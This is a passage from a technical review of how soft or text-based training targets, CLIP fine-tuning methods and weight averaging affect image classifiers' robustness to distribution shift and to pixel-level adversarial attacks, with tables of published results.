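| One-hot | 0.47 | 93.2% | 70.0% |
| Spectrogram | 11.35 | 92.7% | 69.5% |
| Shuffled spectrogram | 11.35 | 92.9% | 69.4% |
| Random patches | 12.00 | 93.1% | 70.6% |
| Single number | 0.00 | 89.4% | 24.5% |

Chen and colleagues attacked these models with the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step of size ε in the direction that raises the loss, and with an iterative version that takes five steps of ε/5. They ran each attack in two forms, one that pushed the output away from the correct target and one that pulled it towards a randomly chosen wrong one. They varied ε from 0.05 to 0.3 in increments of 0.05. If these values apply to the normalised images, as the paper's description suggests, they correspond to about 2.6/255 to 15/255.

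Models trained with spectrograms, shuffled spectrograms or random patches as targets were much more accurate under attack than the one-hot models across both datasets, all three networks and all four attacks. Matrices of uniform random numbers did similarly well, while the single-number targets did worse than the other matrices. The paper plots robust accuracy as curves and gives no table of values.

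These results are evidence against relations between categories as the explanation, since the random matrices contain none and there is no reason for a spectrogram of "cat" to resemble one of "dog". Chen and colleagues also plotted CIFAR-10 results for targets from two language models, BERT and GloVe. Those targets do contain such relations, but Chen and colleagues did not claim that meaning added any benefit.

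Their explanation is that targets with many dimensions and high entropy give a stronger training signal. The entropy figures are less informative than they seem, because any 64 by 64 matrix whose 4,096 values all differ has an entropy of 12 bits. Models trained on short random vectors also resisted the attacks about as well as those trained on the large matrices, so the robustness didn't require many dimensions.

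Besides having different targets, the new models had extra layers to produce the matrices, trained for 600 passes through the data instead of 200, and used a distance-based loss instead of cross-entropy. Chen and colleagues argue that the loss isn't responsible for the benefits, because models trained on short random vectors used the same loss and still gained less when training data were scarce. This argument doesn't extend to attacks, where those models did just as well.

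Gradient masking is a serious possibility because the attack maximised the loss, while the classifier chose the nearest target. Suppose the output is a single number, the correct target is 0 and the only wrong target is 10. Pushing the output to −8 greatly increases the loss, but 0 is still the nearest target, so the answer doesn't change. An adaptive attack would maximise the distance to the correct target minus the distance to the nearest wrong one. The targeted version of the attack, which aimed at a random wrong target, avoids part of this problem, but a random target is often harder to reach than the nearest one.

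Chen and colleagues don't describe any adaptive or gradient-free attacks, and five steps is few for an iterative attack. Their experiment therefore shows that changing the target can defeat some simple attacks, even when the change doesn't involve category relations, but it doesn't establish whether the models are robust.

### Distributions of human answers

People's answers are a more informative source of soft targets. For CIFAR-10H, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected about 50 human judgements for each of the 10,000 images in CIFAR-10's test set. If 30 people call a blurred picture a cat and 20 call it a dog, its target is 0.6 for cat and 0.4 for dog. Classifiers trained on these distributions generalised better to test images increasingly unlike the training data, and were more robust to adversarial attacks, than classifiers trained on one-hot labels.

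Such targets reflect relations between categories, since people confuse cats with dogs more often than with lorries. But each target is specific to one image, so a sharp photograph of a cat may get a target of 1 for cat, as in one-hot training. The targets therefore also reflect how ambiguous each picture is, and this could help even if the wrong answers were unrelated to the right one. Shuffling the values among the wrong categories would separate the effect of ambiguity from that of category relations. The result under attack is also weaker evidence because soft targets can mask gradients.

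### Category trees and word vectors

A tree or a set of word vectors gives every image in a category the same soft target, so it encodes relations without information about individual pictures. *Beyond One-Hot-Encoding* mixed one-hot targets with similarities s between categories:

t = β · one-hot + (1 − β) · s

One version took the similarity s from a category tree for CIFAR-100, in which the 100 categories form 20 groups, then 8, 4 and 2. Two categories are more similar the more levels of the tree they share, so maple is more similar to oak than to rocket. The other version used GloVe word vectors, which place "sea" near "shark" and "whale", although a tree puts "sea" far from any animal.

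The table compares the best mixture of each kind, with β = 0.4 for the tree and 0.7 for the word vectors. Severity is the average number of levels up from the correct category to the smallest group that also contains the wrong answer.

| Target | Wrong category | Wrong group of 20 | Wrong group of 2 | Severity of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 22.5% | 14.0% | 3.0% | 2.36 |
| With category tree | 22.7% | 13.6% | 2.3% | 2.22 |
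| With word vectors | 22.2% | 13.6% | 2.7% | 2.31 |

The new targets hardly changed how often the network was wrong, but its mistakes became milder. Average severity also fell when correct answers were included and counted as 0, so the drop didn't come from adding mild mistakes. Over all test images, the average fell from 0.531 to 0.504 with the tree and 0.512 with the word vectors.

Including relations between categories in the training targets can also lower accuracy. An earlier method that derives soft labels from the tree reached a severity of 2.21 in one setting, about the same as the best mixture, but got the category wrong 32.6% of the time. It lost ten points of accuracy without making milder mistakes than the mixture did.

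*Beyond One-Hot-Encoding* speculates that such targets might make the boundaries between categories smoother and so harder to attack, for example by moving turtles away from rifles. But an attacker needs to reach only one wrong category, and targets that bring huskies closer to malamutes could make it easier to cause confusion between those two. An attack that could produce only such mild errors would do less harm, but robust accuracy would still count them as failures.

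### Soft labels on frozen features

Shi, Gare and colleagues tested whether targets based on a category tree improve accuracy under distribution shift. They froze six networks and trained two linear probes on ImageNet for each. The baseline probe used cross-entropy with one-hot labels. The other probe added a second loss whose soft labels came from the LCA distances between categories in WordNet. The final classifier was a weighted average of the two probes. The table shows this classifier's gain over the baseline in percentage points.

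| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 6.0 | 5.9 | 2.3 |
| ViT-B | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| ViT-L | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| Swin | 0.1 | −0.1 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 1.2 |

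ResNet-50 improved most, from 36.5% to 42.5% on ImageNet-R, while its ImageNet accuracy rose only from 79.5% to 79.8%. The other networks gained 1.0 to 1.9 points on ImageNet-R. Since ImageNet accuracy barely changed, nearly all of these gains are effective robustness, unlike the gains from hierarchical prompts. The networks had already learned their features, so the improvement came entirely from how the last layer used them. This is the most favourable evidence for the conjecture among the experiments on targets.

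However, the comparison changed both the training labels and the number of probes. The baseline was a single linear probe, while the final classifier averaged the weights of two. This gives the same result as averaging their scores, so the final classifier was a small ensemble. Averaging the baseline with a second probe trained on meaningless soft labels would show how much of the gain came from WordNet.

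Shi, Gare and colleagues also trained probes on ResNet-18 with the trees they had built from trained models. In a setting that gave up a little ImageNet accuracy for more accuracy under distribution shift, the WordNet tree raised accuracy on ImageNet-R by 3.2 points. A tree from an OpenCLIP model raised it by 1.8 points, and trees from two small ImageNet classifiers raised it by 0.5 points each. They did not test a shuffled tree in this experiment.

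The order of these gains suggests that the quality of the relations matters, at least for renditions, because the gains should have been similar if any soft label worked equally well. On ImageNet-A the order was different. WordNet added 0.4 points and the other trees added up to 1.0, but ResNet-18 recognises so few of those images that the differences mean little.

### Targets from the spelling of names

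Abramov (2026), in *Complexity Induction*, took the similarities from the category names themselves. The images showed circles, rectangles and triangles in red, blue, green or yellow, and each of the 12 combinations was a separate category with a name such as "red-circle". Two names were similar to the extent that they shared words, weighted by length:

S = letters in shared words / letters in all the different words

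"Red-circle" and "blue-circle" share the six letters of "circle" out of 13, so S is about 0.46. For "red-circle" and "red-triangle", S is 3/17, or about 0.18. In the soft target, the correct category started at 1 and every other category at its S with the correct category, and the values were then rescaled to add up to 1.

Abramov left two of the twelve combinations out of the training images and tested whether the network could recognise them. With one-hot targets it never did, although it classified the other ten with over 99% accuracy. Training adjusts each class's score using the gradient p − t, the predicted probability minus the target. If no training image shows a red circle, the one-hot target for "red-circle" is always 0, so training only pushes its score down. With soft targets, images of blue circles and red triangles push that score up whenever the predicted probability is below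 the target.

The table shows average accuracy on four left-out combinations, which Abramov tested in two pairs. For the second column, Abramov first trained the network on one-hot targets, then trained only a new last layer on soft targets. For the last two columns, the first stage also included copies of the training images with false labels, chosen either by similarity of name or at random.

| Left-out category | Soft targets throughout | New last layer only | After similar false labels | After random false labels |
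|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 70.8% | 70.7% | 93.5% | 55.4% |
| Yellow triangle | 56.7% | 83.8% | 88.7% | 67.0% |
| Green circle | 41.9% | 74.3% | 87.0% | 58.3% |
| Blue triangle | 0.2% | 10.4% | 37.6% | 29.5% |

The second column shows that one-hot training had already partly separated colour from shape, but nothing in the training made the network's last layer use that information for a category without examples. This agrees with the experiment on merged CIFAR-10 categories, where the features also contained more information than the labels required.

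The last two columns compare false labels based on shared words with the same number of random false labels, a control that most studies of training targets lack. The labels based on shared words helped much more. So relations between categories mattered here, and they improved the features, not just the last layer.

The design made this unusually easy because the names described exactly the two properties that varied in the pictures. With ordinary names, shared words would connect a hot dog with a sheepdog, though they look different. Abramov also tested new combinations of familiar colours and shapes. This is closer to recognising a category without training images than to recognising a sketch of a familiar one.

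### Softer targets for CLIP

CLIP's target for a batch is the identity matrix, and one way to soften it is distillation, which uses another model's probabilities as the target instead. For the husky photograph from the earlier example, a trained CLIP model gives the three captions probabilities of about 0.88, 0.12 and 0. Training a second model on these values instead of (1, 0, 0) partly rewards it for placing the malamute caption near the image.

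Chung, Jang and colleagues (2026) extended CLIP-KD, an earlier method of this kind, in *CLIP-RD*. They point out that rotating all of the student's embeddings together leaves its image-caption cosines unchanged, so copying the teacher's probabilities doesn't determine how the two models' embeddings line up. CLIP-RD therefore also matches similarities between the teacher's image embeddings and the student's caption embeddings, and between the two models' embeddings of the same type (image or caption).

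With a large teacher trained on 400 million image-text pairs, CLIP-RD raised a student's ImageNet accuracy to 57.2%, from 55.4% with CLIP-KD. The gains under distribution shift were similar, at 1.1 points on ImageNet-V2, 2.0 on ImageNet-R and 1.3 on ImageNet-Sketch. Without distillation, the student reached 35.5% on ImageNet, but much of that difference could come from the teacher's larger training set.

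Experiments in which the teacher and student learned from the same 9.4 million pairs avoid this problem. The teacher was a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, and the student was a smaller network, MobileViT-S.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 35.5% | 31.1% | 46.8% | 24.5% |
| Student alone | 31.6% | 26.4% | 38.8% | 19.3% |
| Student with CLIP-KD | 35.3% | 30.0% | 43.9% | 22.8% |
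| Student with CLIP-RD | 36.1% | 30.9% | 45.7% | 23.6% |

The CLIP-RD student was more accurate than its teacher on ImageNet but slightly less accurate on all three shifted sets. The teacher was trained on one-hot batch targets, so the softer targets made the student more accurate without making it more robust than a model of similar accuracy. The two networks differ in design, which could hide a small gain in robustness. Both distillation methods also train the student to copy the teacher's embeddings directly, so the gain in accuracy isn't due to relations alone.

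Another approach keeps the identity matrix and adds a penalty on the geometry of the embeddings. CyCLIP, which improved coarse classification more than fine classification, penalises any difference between the similarity of two images and the similarity of their captions:

(uᵢ·uⱼ − vᵢ·vⱼ)²

If the captions of a husky and a malamute have similar embeddings, the penalty pulls the embeddings of their photographs together. A second penalty pushes the cosine similarity between the husky photograph and the malamute caption to equal the cosine similarity between the malamute photograph and the husky caption.

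Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AspectCLIP*, object that captions describe only part of a picture. If two photographs of airliners look alike but one caption describes the plane and the other the style of the picture, CyCLIP would push the photographs apart. AspectCLIP uses a language model to sort the captions into four groups, including natural scenery and artistic illustrations. It then applies CyCLIP's penalties in full within each group, but across groups it compares each pair only with the other groups' averages.

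Yao and colleagues trained all the models on the three-million-image version of Conceptual Captions with a ResNet-50. CyCLIP scored 21.5% on ImageNet, compared with 19.9% for CLIP, and beat CLIP by 1.9 points on ImageNet-Sketch and 2.5 on ImageNet-R. AspectCLIP added only 0.4 points on ImageNet-Sketch, where it reached 12.1%. All these models are so weak that small differences under distribution shift are weak evidence of how a strong model would behave.

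AspectCLIP's largest reported gain is on ImageNet-V2, where accuracy rose from CyCLIP's 21.1% to 24.2%. This gain is hard to interpret because AspectCLIP's top five guesses included the correct answer for 45.4% of ImageNet-V2 images but only 41.7% of ImageNet images, although ImageNet-V2 is normally harder and was harder for both CLIP and CyCLIP. A difference in the test images or the scoring might explain its ImageNet-V2 results better than robustness does.

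The experiments on CLIP-RD and AspectCLIP did not include deliberate attacks, and neither did those with category trees, word vectors and spelling. Among the studies that did attack models trained on new targets, *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* and *Guidance Through Surrogate* tested for false robustness, and both found it in models trained with label smoothing.

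## Fine-tuning CLIP with class labels or with text

People who use CLIP often fine-tune it on labelled images from their own task, usually with one-hot targets. Comparing this with text-based fine-tuning of the same pretrained model changes only the later supervision. If relations between categories help make CLIP robust to distribution shift, fine-tuning with text should preserve more of that robustness than fine-tuning with class labels.

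### A new last layer

Radford and colleagues froze the image encoder of their best CLIP model and trained a linear classifier on its embeddings with ImageNet's labels. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the seven shifted sets fell slightly. Only ImageNet-V2 showed a clear gain. The largest drops were 4.7 points on ImageNet-R, 3.8 on ObjectNet, 2.8 on sketches and 1.9 on ImageNet-A. A model that gains 9 points on ImageNet would normally gain on sketches too, so almost all of CLIP's effective robustness disappeared.

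Radford and colleagues also trained classifiers on 1 to 128 images per category. These classifiers had less effective robustness than the zero-shot model but more than the fully trained classifier, and their robustness shrank as the number of images grew. With 16 images per category, the classifier matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but did worse under distribution shift, so higher ImageNet accuracy alone doesn't explain the loss of robustness.

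All these tests used the same image embeddings and differed only in the categories' weight vectors. CLIP's text encoder computes the vector for "husky" from words that accompany every kind of husky picture, while the new vector is fitted only to ImageNet's photographs. This difference probably explains the loss, though Radford and colleagues did not settle the question.

### How robustness fades during training

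Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, measured effective robustness after each pass through the fine-tuning data. They mostly used BiT models, a family of ResNets that Google pretrained on labelled images. Effective robustness rose, peaked partway through fine-tuning, then fell. By the end, none remained on ImageNet-V2, though some remained on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. During the decline, accuracy on the shifted images still rose, but by less than the rise in ImageNet accuracy predicts. Networks that started from random weights never showed much effective robustness.

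The BiT models had learned from category labels, without captions. Andreassen and colleagues also turned one of them into a zero-shot classifier by matching the categories of its pretraining set, JFT, to ImageNet's. Its ImageNet accuracy was about 5 points below CLIP's, but it had as much effective robustness as CLIP on ImageNet-V2. A model can therefore gain and lose this kind of robustness without language supervision.

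When Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet classifier on CIFAR-10, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet photographs into the fine-tuning data kept that accuracy at 63% but did not increase effective robustness.

### Averaging the weights

A simple remedy works much better. WiSE-FT, from Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, has two steps.

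1. Fine-tune CLIP on labelled images with the usual cross-entropy loss, starting from the zero-shot classifier. This can change either the last layer alone or the whole image encoder as well.
2. Average each weight of the fine-tuned model, θ₁, with the corresponding weight of the original, θ₀:

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the images the model will be used on. The result is a single network that takes no more compute to run than the original. The table shows their results for the largest CLIP model. The last column gives the average over the five shifted versions of ImageNet.

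| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | Average under shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 76.6% | 89.0% | 77.7% | 73.4% |
| Last layer fine-tuned | 85.2% | 85.3% | 76.1% | 72.6% |
| Last layer, averaged | 83.7% | 89.6% | 79.7% | 75.9% |
| Whole model fine-tuned | 86.2% | 79.8% | 65.4% | 68.6% |
| Whole model, averaged | 86.8% | 89.4% | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Averaging the original model with one fully fine-tuned on only one-hot labels raised accuracy under distribution shift by 8.3 points and ImageNet accuracy by 0.6 points.

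If fine-tuning changes only the last layer, averaging the two models' weights is the same as averaging their scores. The zero-shot model has the larger gap between its top two scores on most shifted images, and the fine-tuned model has the larger gap on ImageNet photographs, so the average tends to follow whichever model is better. It is more surprising that averaging works for whole networks, since averaging two networks that started from different random weights normally gives a useless one. Here the fine-tuned model started from the zero-shot model's weights, and accuracy stays high all along the straight line between the two sets of weights.

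Wortsman and colleagues also found that ordinary fine-tuning is very sensitive to its settings. Changing the learning rate by a factor of ten changed ImageNet accuracy by only 0.3 points, but changed accuracy under distribution shift by up to 8 points. Any comparison with ordinary fine-tuning therefore depends on how well the researchers chose its settings.

### Fine-tuning with the original loss

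*Finetune like you pretrain* (Goyal, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes FLYP, a fine-tuning procedure that replaces the class number with text.

1. Turn each image's label into a caption with a template, such as "a photo of a husky".
2. Compute CLIP's contrastive loss on a batch of images and these captions, and update both the image encoder and the text encoder.
3. Classify new images as zero-shot CLIP does, but with the updated encoders.

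Goyal and colleagues compared FLYP with several methods that use one-hot labels, including LP-FT, which trains a linear probe and then fine-tunes the whole image encoder from there. The table gives results for a medium-sized CLIP model, ViT-B/16. The last two columns show results with weight averaging, using the α that gave the highest accuracy on held-out ImageNet photographs.

| Method | ImageNet | Average under shift | ImageNet, averaged | Under shift, averaged |
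|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 68.3% | 58.7% | | |
| Linear probe | 79.9% | 57.2% | 80.0% | 58.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.4% | 54.8% | 82.5% | 61.3% |
| LP-FT | 81.8% | 60.5% | 82.1% | 61.8% |
| FLYP | 82.6% | 60.2% | 82.9% | 63.2% |

FLYP beat ordinary fine-tuning by 1.2 points on ImageNet and 5.4 points under distribution shift. But LP-FT, which used one-hot labels in both stages, did just as well under shift. FLYP also reduced some of CLIP's original ability, lowering accuracy on ImageNet-R from 77.7% to 71.4%.

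FLYP's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning varies a great deal between papers. Goyal and colleagues' results under shift, excluding ObjectNet, average 55.3% for ordinary fine-tuning and 60.5% for FLYP. For the same model and test sets, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) quote 59.1% and 60.6% in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, a gap of 1.5 points rather than about 5. In *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026), FLYP did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on a smaller CLIP model, scoring 72.2% against 74.9% on ImageNet and 55.3% against 56.6% under shift. That comparison used one training schedule for every method, whereas Goyal and colleagues tuned each method separately.

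### What FLYP isolates

A template caption contains the same information about an image as its one-hot label. FLYP therefore tests whether it helps to compute category vectors from names with a shared text encoder, not whether image descriptions help. Because the categories share this encoder, unlike in an ordinary classifier, a training step on "Norfolk terrier" also moves the vector for "Norwich terrier".

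Goyal and colleagues tested this feature separately from the loss. They again computed the category vectors with the text encoder and updated both encoders, but used ordinary cross-entropy over all the categories. This version did much worse than FLYP on ImageNet. They also tested it on iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs whose shifted test set comes from different cameras. There it scored 2 points lower than FLYP on the familiar cameras and 0.6 points lower on the new ones. Ties between category names therefore don't fully explain FLYP's results.

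When Goyal and colleagues froze the text encoder, which keeps the relations between class names exactly as CLIP learned them, results got worse on both datasets. On iWildCam, they fell by 2.5 points on familiar cameras and 1.3 on new ones. Varying the wording didn't help either, since one template worked as well as 80.

They conclude that FLYP works because it matches pretraining. The match is only approximate, since CLIP learned from varied captions in batches of 32,768 and FLYP uses template captions in batches of 512. A more specific possible reason is that FLYP compares each image only with the categories in its batch, and a batch of 512 ImageNet photographs contains about 400 of the 1,000 categories. Wen and colleagues found that limiting a classifier to random subsets of categories reduced its bias towards common ones, and a similar effect could help FLYP. Training an ordinary classifier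 with the same limit would test this without any text.

### Synthetic captions

A template caption leaves out everything that distinguishes one husky from another, which is the detail that matters in Xue and colleagues' theory. Enomoto and Yamaguchi (2026), in *MultiModal Fine-tuning with Synthetic Captions*, added such detail to labelled datasets. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each image with its category name and asked for three descriptions of about 50 words each, one of its general appearance, one of its shape and one of its texture. They put "a photo of a" and the category name before each description and fine-tuned CLIP on the results. The loss was CLIP's own plus a term that matches an image to captions of other images in its category. They classified a new image by comparing it with the average embedding of all the captions for each category.

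On 12 datasets of birds, cars, food, satellite images and other subjects, average accuracy was as follows.

| Image encoder | One-hot labels | FLYP | Synthetic captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | 81.5% | 82.1% |
| ViT-B/32 | 84.4% | 86.7% | 86.8% |

Most of the gain came with the change from one-hot labels to FLYP. Together, the descriptions, the extra loss term and the new way of classifying added only 0.6 and 0.2 points. These averages come from ordinary test images, so they don't show whether detailed captions preserve robustness.

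### Which method leads

Several newer methods build on FLYP by keeping the model close to its original state. *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) adds a constraint that preserves the geometry of the image and text embeddings. *StarFT* (2025) found that recent robust methods still picked up spurious correlations. It adds misleading features to the text prompts and trains the model to respond to them as the original CLIP does.

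*TRACER* (Asadollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines the contrastive loss with distillation from a second model, the teacher. Earlier methods used a teacher that averages the student's recent weights. That teacher becomes more like the student over time, so it restrains the student less just as the student is losing robustness. TRACER's teacher averages the weights from all of training and counts the earliest and latest more heavily, so the original CLIP always remains part of the average.

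Morelli and colleagues went back to one-hot labels and used no text during fine-tuning. The simplest version of their approach adds a penalty to the cross-entropy loss:

λ‖r − r₀‖²

Here r is the fine-tuned model's embedding of a training image and r₀ is the original model's. SAE-FT, the paper's main method, uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits each embedding into a few recognisable features. For a fire truck, these might include "ladder" and "red paint". SAE-FT lets fine-tuning strengthen or weaken the features already present in an image's embedding but penalises adding new ones.

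The table compares these methods on ViT-B/16, with averages over ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch. TRACER's figures come from its own paper, and the rest come from Morelli and colleagues.

| Method | Fine-tuning target | ImageNet | Average under shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | None | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | One-hot | 81.3% | 59.1% |
| FLYP | Text | 82.6% | 60.6% |
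| WiSE-FT | One-hot | 81.7% | 64.4% |
| StarFT | Text | 82.9% | 64.4% |
| Penalty on embedding changes | One-hot | 82.8% | 64.5% |
| SAE-FT | One-hot | 82.9% | 64.6% |
| TRACER | Text | 82.8% | 65.5% |

TRACER leads by about a point under distribution shift, but not with every model. With a ResNet-50, TRACER, FLYP and an intermediate method called CaRot were within 0.03 points of each other under shift. With a larger transformer, TRACER averaged 75.3% over five shifted datasets, while WiSE-FT had reached 76.9% in 2021 with a version of that model that takes larger images.

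More important for the conjecture, the penalty on embedding changes beat FLYP by 3.9 points under shift while using one-hot labels. All the methods that scored above 64% keep the model close to the original CLIP in some way, and some of them train on one-hot labels while others train on text.

### Erased relations or distorted features

The effects of fine-tuning on CLIP have two possible explanations. One-hot targets may erase the relations between categories that CLIP learned from language. Alternatively, training on any narrow set of images may distort the features CLIP needs for other images, whatever the target.

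Morelli and colleagues used a similarity score to measure how much fine-tuning changes the features. The score is 1 when two models arrange the same images identically apart from rotation and scale. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the similarity to the original CLIP to 0.40, and only 19% of the autoencoder's features survived. WiSE-FT's model scored 0.83 and kept 43% of the features. The model trained with the penalty on embedding changes scored 1.00 and kept 67%. The models ranked in the same order on robustness, but this comparison can't separate the two explanations, because a penalty that preserves the whole arrangement also preserves the relations between categories.

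Fine-tuning with text is a better test, since it should do little harm to robustness if one-hot targets are to blame. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned BASIC-L, a larger model similar to CLIP, on ImageNet with a contrastive loss. Averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones raised accuracy under distribution shift by more than 7 points, so fine-tuning had greatly reduced robustness despite the contrastive loss. FLYP's drop on ImageNet-R is also evidence against blaming one-hot targets, as is the finding that freezing the text encoder made FLYP worse.

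Asadollahzadeh and colleagues' theory suggests why the target may matter so little. They model the image encoder as a matrix W and fine-tune it from its original value W₀ towards fixed text targets. Training ends at

W = W₀(I − P) + W*

where P picks out the directions in which the fine-tuning images vary and W* is the smallest matrix that fits the new targets. Fine-tuning overwrites everything CLIP had learned about those directions and leaves the others alone. The targets affect only W*, so the same loss would occur with one-hot targets.

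A small nonlinear model that had learned to match digits with text showed similar forgetting. Fine-tuning its image encoder on coloured digits reduced its accuracy on the original digits from 96.8% to 59.0%, even though the text encoder stayed frozen. Distillation from the original model prevented nearly all of this loss.

Distorted features can't be the whole explanation, because Radford and colleagues' linear classifier lost most of CLIP's effective robustness without changing the image encoder. Category relations might play a part in the last layer. Shi, Gare and colleagues improved linear probes under shift by adding soft labels from WordNet, though some of that gain may have come from averaging two probes. But methods unrelated to categories can also help. In *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) blended pairs of training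 images step by step and fine-tuned CLIP with a penalty for output that changed in a complicated way between the two images. With one-hot labels, this raised accuracy from 81.4% to 82.2% on ImageNet and from 53.7% to 55.3% under shift.

Overall, the evidence favours distorted features as the main cause of the damage to the image encoder. Running FLYP with shuffled names, so that "malamute" stood for lorries and "lorry" for malamutes, would test the role of category relations more directly. Each category would still have its own caption, but the text encoder would connect the wrong categories. The original names would have the advantage of matching what CLIP already knows, so a fair comparison would require teaching the text encoder the new names first.

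## Attacks on ordinary CLIP models

Fine-tuning can remove much of CLIP's robustness to distribution shift. But even before fine-tuning, an ordinary CLIP model, meaning one without adversarial training, has little robustness to deliberate attack. Tiny pixel changes fool it, as they fool label-trained classifiers. A word written in the picture can also change CLIP's answer, a weakness that label-trained classifiers lack.

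### Following the gradient of image-text similarity

Projected gradient descent works on a zero-shot classifier as it does on any other, even though a zero-shot classifier has no trained last layer. The embeddings of the category names stay fixed, so each category's probability depends only on the pixels, and the attacker can compute how every pixel value affects it. To make CLIP label a photograph of a husky "lorry", the attacker follows the gradient of log p(lorry) while staying within the perturbation budget.

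The gradient reaches the pixels through the image embedding u. If vₖ is the text embedding of category k and s is the scale, then, leaving aside the step that gives u length 1,

∂ log p(lorry) / ∂u = s (v_lorry − Σₖ pₖ vₖ)

This is the same difference between target and prediction that training uses, but here it changes the picture instead of the model. It moves the image embedding towards "lorry" and away from the names that CLIP currently scores highly.

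The attacker can change each pixel value only slightly, but an image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values. In the earlier example, the husky photograph scored 30 for "a husky" and 15 for "a lorry". With a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, the attacker can close this gap of 15 if the difference between the scores changes by an average of 0.0032 per unit of change in each pixel value, because 150,528 × 0.031 × 0.0032 is about 15. "A malamute" scored 28, so the gap is only 2 and the average needed is about an eighth as large. This arithmetic is the same whether a model learned its scores from captions or from one-hot labels.

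### Reworded labels and related targets

In *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime* (January 2021), Fort attacked CLIP on CIFAR-10 images a week after OpenAI announced the model. CLIP classified 87.37% of the unaltered test images correctly. An attack typically needed fewer than 100 steps to make CLIP give a wrong category a probability above 90%, and the altered images still looked much like the originals.

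Fort changed the category names after the attack. CLIP labelled an altered airplane image "frog", and labelled it "toad" when that word replaced "frog" on the list. If it labelled an altered cat image "dog", it also labelled it "hound" when the options were "kitty", "hound" and "automobile". The attacks also carried over to vague descriptions, though much less reliably. An airplane image altered to resemble a deer matched "animal that lives in the forest and has antlers".

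The geometry of the text embeddings explains this. Suppose the attack adds 0.1 times the embedding of "dog" to the image embedding, and that "dog" has a cosine of 0.9 with "hound" and 0.7 with "automobile" (invented numbers). The image's similarity rises by 0.09 to "hound" and by 0.07 to "automobile". At a scale of 100, the score for "hound" rises by 2 points more than the score for "automobile". This multiplies the odds of "hound" over "automobile" by about 7, although the attacker used neither word.

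The transfer is therefore evidence that CLIP represents related categories as related, and that this doesn't protect it from attack. If anything, it helps the attacker, since one altered picture works against many wordings of the categories. Fort concluded that the picture resembles CLIP's broad concept of a dog and doesn't just exploit a quirk of one label. Fort set no fixed perturbation budget and gave no success rate for the reworded lists, so the demonstration shows that such attacks exist and are easy to find, but it doesn't show how CLIP's robustness compares with that of other models.

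Relations between categories also affect attacks on label-trained models. In *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models*, Filus and Cruz-Duarte (2025) attacked three ImageNet classifiers with five methods. For each image, they targeted either the most or the least similar category, and in one version they measured similarity with CLIP's embeddings of the category names. The attacks reached the target 55% of the time when it was the most similar category and 39% when it was the least similar.

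But the attacks changed the label of roughly 80% of the images in both cases. When an attack failed to make the model label a husky as a lorry, it usually still caused some other wrong label. Relations between categories affected which label the model chose much more than whether it made a mistake.

### Robust accuracy beside label-trained models

Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, compared CLIP with ImageNet classifiers of the same network design. They ran ten pixel attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs at a budget of 8/255. The table shows four of them. The first two use the model's own gradient, one in a single step and the other in twelve. The third computes the pixel changes on a different network, a ResNet-152, and applies them unaltered to the photographs given to the tested model. The fourth estimates the gradient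 from the model's outputs.

| Network and training | Unaltered | One step | Twelve steps | From ResNet-152 | Outputs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, labels | 76.1% | 8.3% | 0.1% | 56.2% | 57.9% |
| ResNet-50, CLIP | 59.9% | 5.9% | 0.0% | 54.3% | 30.5% |
| ViT-B/32, labels | 78.7% | 22.0% | 2.1% | 77.0% | 72.0% |
| ViT-B/32, CLIP | 63.4% | 10.2% | 0.0% | 62.8% | 41.0% |

Twelve gradient steps reduce the accuracy of both kinds of model to almost zero, so the test can't show which kind is weaker at this budget.

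Wang and colleagues also measured the smallest change that fools each model, which avoids this problem. On a scale where 8/255 is 0.031, the median change for the iterative attack was 0.002 for the label-trained ResNet-50 and 0.001 for CLIP's. For ViT-B/32, the medians were 0.004 and 0.001, in the same order. The label-trained networks needed changes two to four times as large, but even 0.004 is only about 1/255, so neither kind of model is reliable against an attacker who has its weights.

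The difference is clearer in the last column, where the attacker sees only outputs. The label-trained ResNet-50 keeps about three quarters of its accuracy, while CLIP's ResNet-50 keeps half. For ViT-B/32, the shares are 91% and 65%. These attacks also used few steps, and more steps would probably reduce the accuracy of all four models further.

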